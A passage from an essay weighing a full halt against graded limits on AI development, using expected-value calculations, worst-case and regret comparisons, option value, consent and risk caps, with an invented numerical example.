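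When future generations are counted, delaying AI loses little value only if nothing else threatens them. Suppose other dangers carry a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction, which advanced AI would remove. A ten-year delay then loses about 1% of the future's value instead of a hundred-millionth. The lost time itself matters little in the long run, but the longer exposure to dangers such as engineered diseases or nuclear war counts in full, as does the chance that a halt becomes permanent.

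### Whether expected value is the right rule

Shendruk objects that probabilities of doom have no data behind them and make guesses look scientific. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, argues that people lack even a clear framework for thinking about what happens when AI systems design their successors. Both are right that the estimates are uncertain. But governments have to choose some policy, and even continuing at full speed makes sense only if the risk is low enough.

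One response is to use a range instead of a single number. Suppose we know only that the full-speed risk in the invented example is between 5% and 90%.

| Policy | Value if the full-speed risk is 5% | Value if it is 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Graded limits | 0.965 | 0.715 |
| Full halt | 0.893 | 0.779 |

A very cautious government could justify either policy. If it chose the policy with the better worst case, it would choose the halt, which scores 0.779 in its worst case against 0.715 for graded limits. If it instead tried to limit how much it could regret its choice, it would narrowly favor graded limits, which could turn out 0.063 worse than the halt, while the halt could turn out 0.072 worse than graded limits. The worst case also depends on which outcomes are included, and adding war or a permanent halt to the table would make the halt look less safe.

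A better reason for caution is that extinction is irreversible, while a halt can be lifted. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the open letter from AI company employees, says that society "may need the option to buy time". For example, if the full-speed risk is equally likely to be 5% or 90%, a government that has to choose at once does best with graded limits, worth 0.840 on average. If it could find out the true risk first, it would choose graded limits at 5% and a halt at 90%, for an average of 0.872. Waiting to find out is therefore worthwhile if it loses less than about 3.6% of the future's value.

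The argument for waiting to learn more is compatible with expected value, since a full calculation would include what people might learn. It assumes that they learn the answer while they can still act on it, and that waiting is safe. A halt keeps more options open than development if it is easy to lift. But it also closes off options if either of two governments can block lifting it, or if a compute overhang makes resuming development too dangerous.

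Consent is a more fundamental difficulty, because expected value treats a risk people accept the same as one others impose on them. Haggstrom's demand for majority consent would rule out a small group of companies gambling with everyone's lives, even at favorable odds. In September 2026, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, which is closer to graded limits than to a halt. But an opinion poll is a weak form of consent, and Americans cannot consent for the rest of the world. A halt would also be imposed on people who never agreed to it, including patients who would rather take the risk from AI than die waiting for a cure.

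Some people would replace the expected-value calculation with a cap on the risk that anyone may impose. A cap does not necessarily settle the choice between the policies either. In the first case of the invented example, where full-speed development carries a 20% risk of catastrophe, graded limits reduce the risk to 6% and a halt reduces it to 3%, so both policies would exceed a cap of 1%.

The last objection is that if the future could hold trillions of trillions of lives, even a tiny chance of saving it outweighs every ordinary consideration, so anyone who describes a large enough disaster could demand almost any sacrifice. One remedy is to ignore probabilities below some level, though any choice of level is arbitrary. Another is to cap how valuable a future can be, as Jones's model caps the value of wealth.

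Most people in this dispute argue from substantial probabilities of catastrophe, and a 5% or 20% chance of extinction would matter on almost any view. But the difference in risk between a halt and graded limits can be tiny even when the risk itself is large. On the long-run view, a halt that lasts ten years longer than graded limits is justified if it reduces the risk by only a millionth of a percentage point, but an equal increase in the danger of war or permanent stagnation would cancel that benefit. Nobody can estimate a treaty's effects that precisely, so if the case for a halt depends on a difference that small, there is no good reason to believe the difference favors a halt at all.
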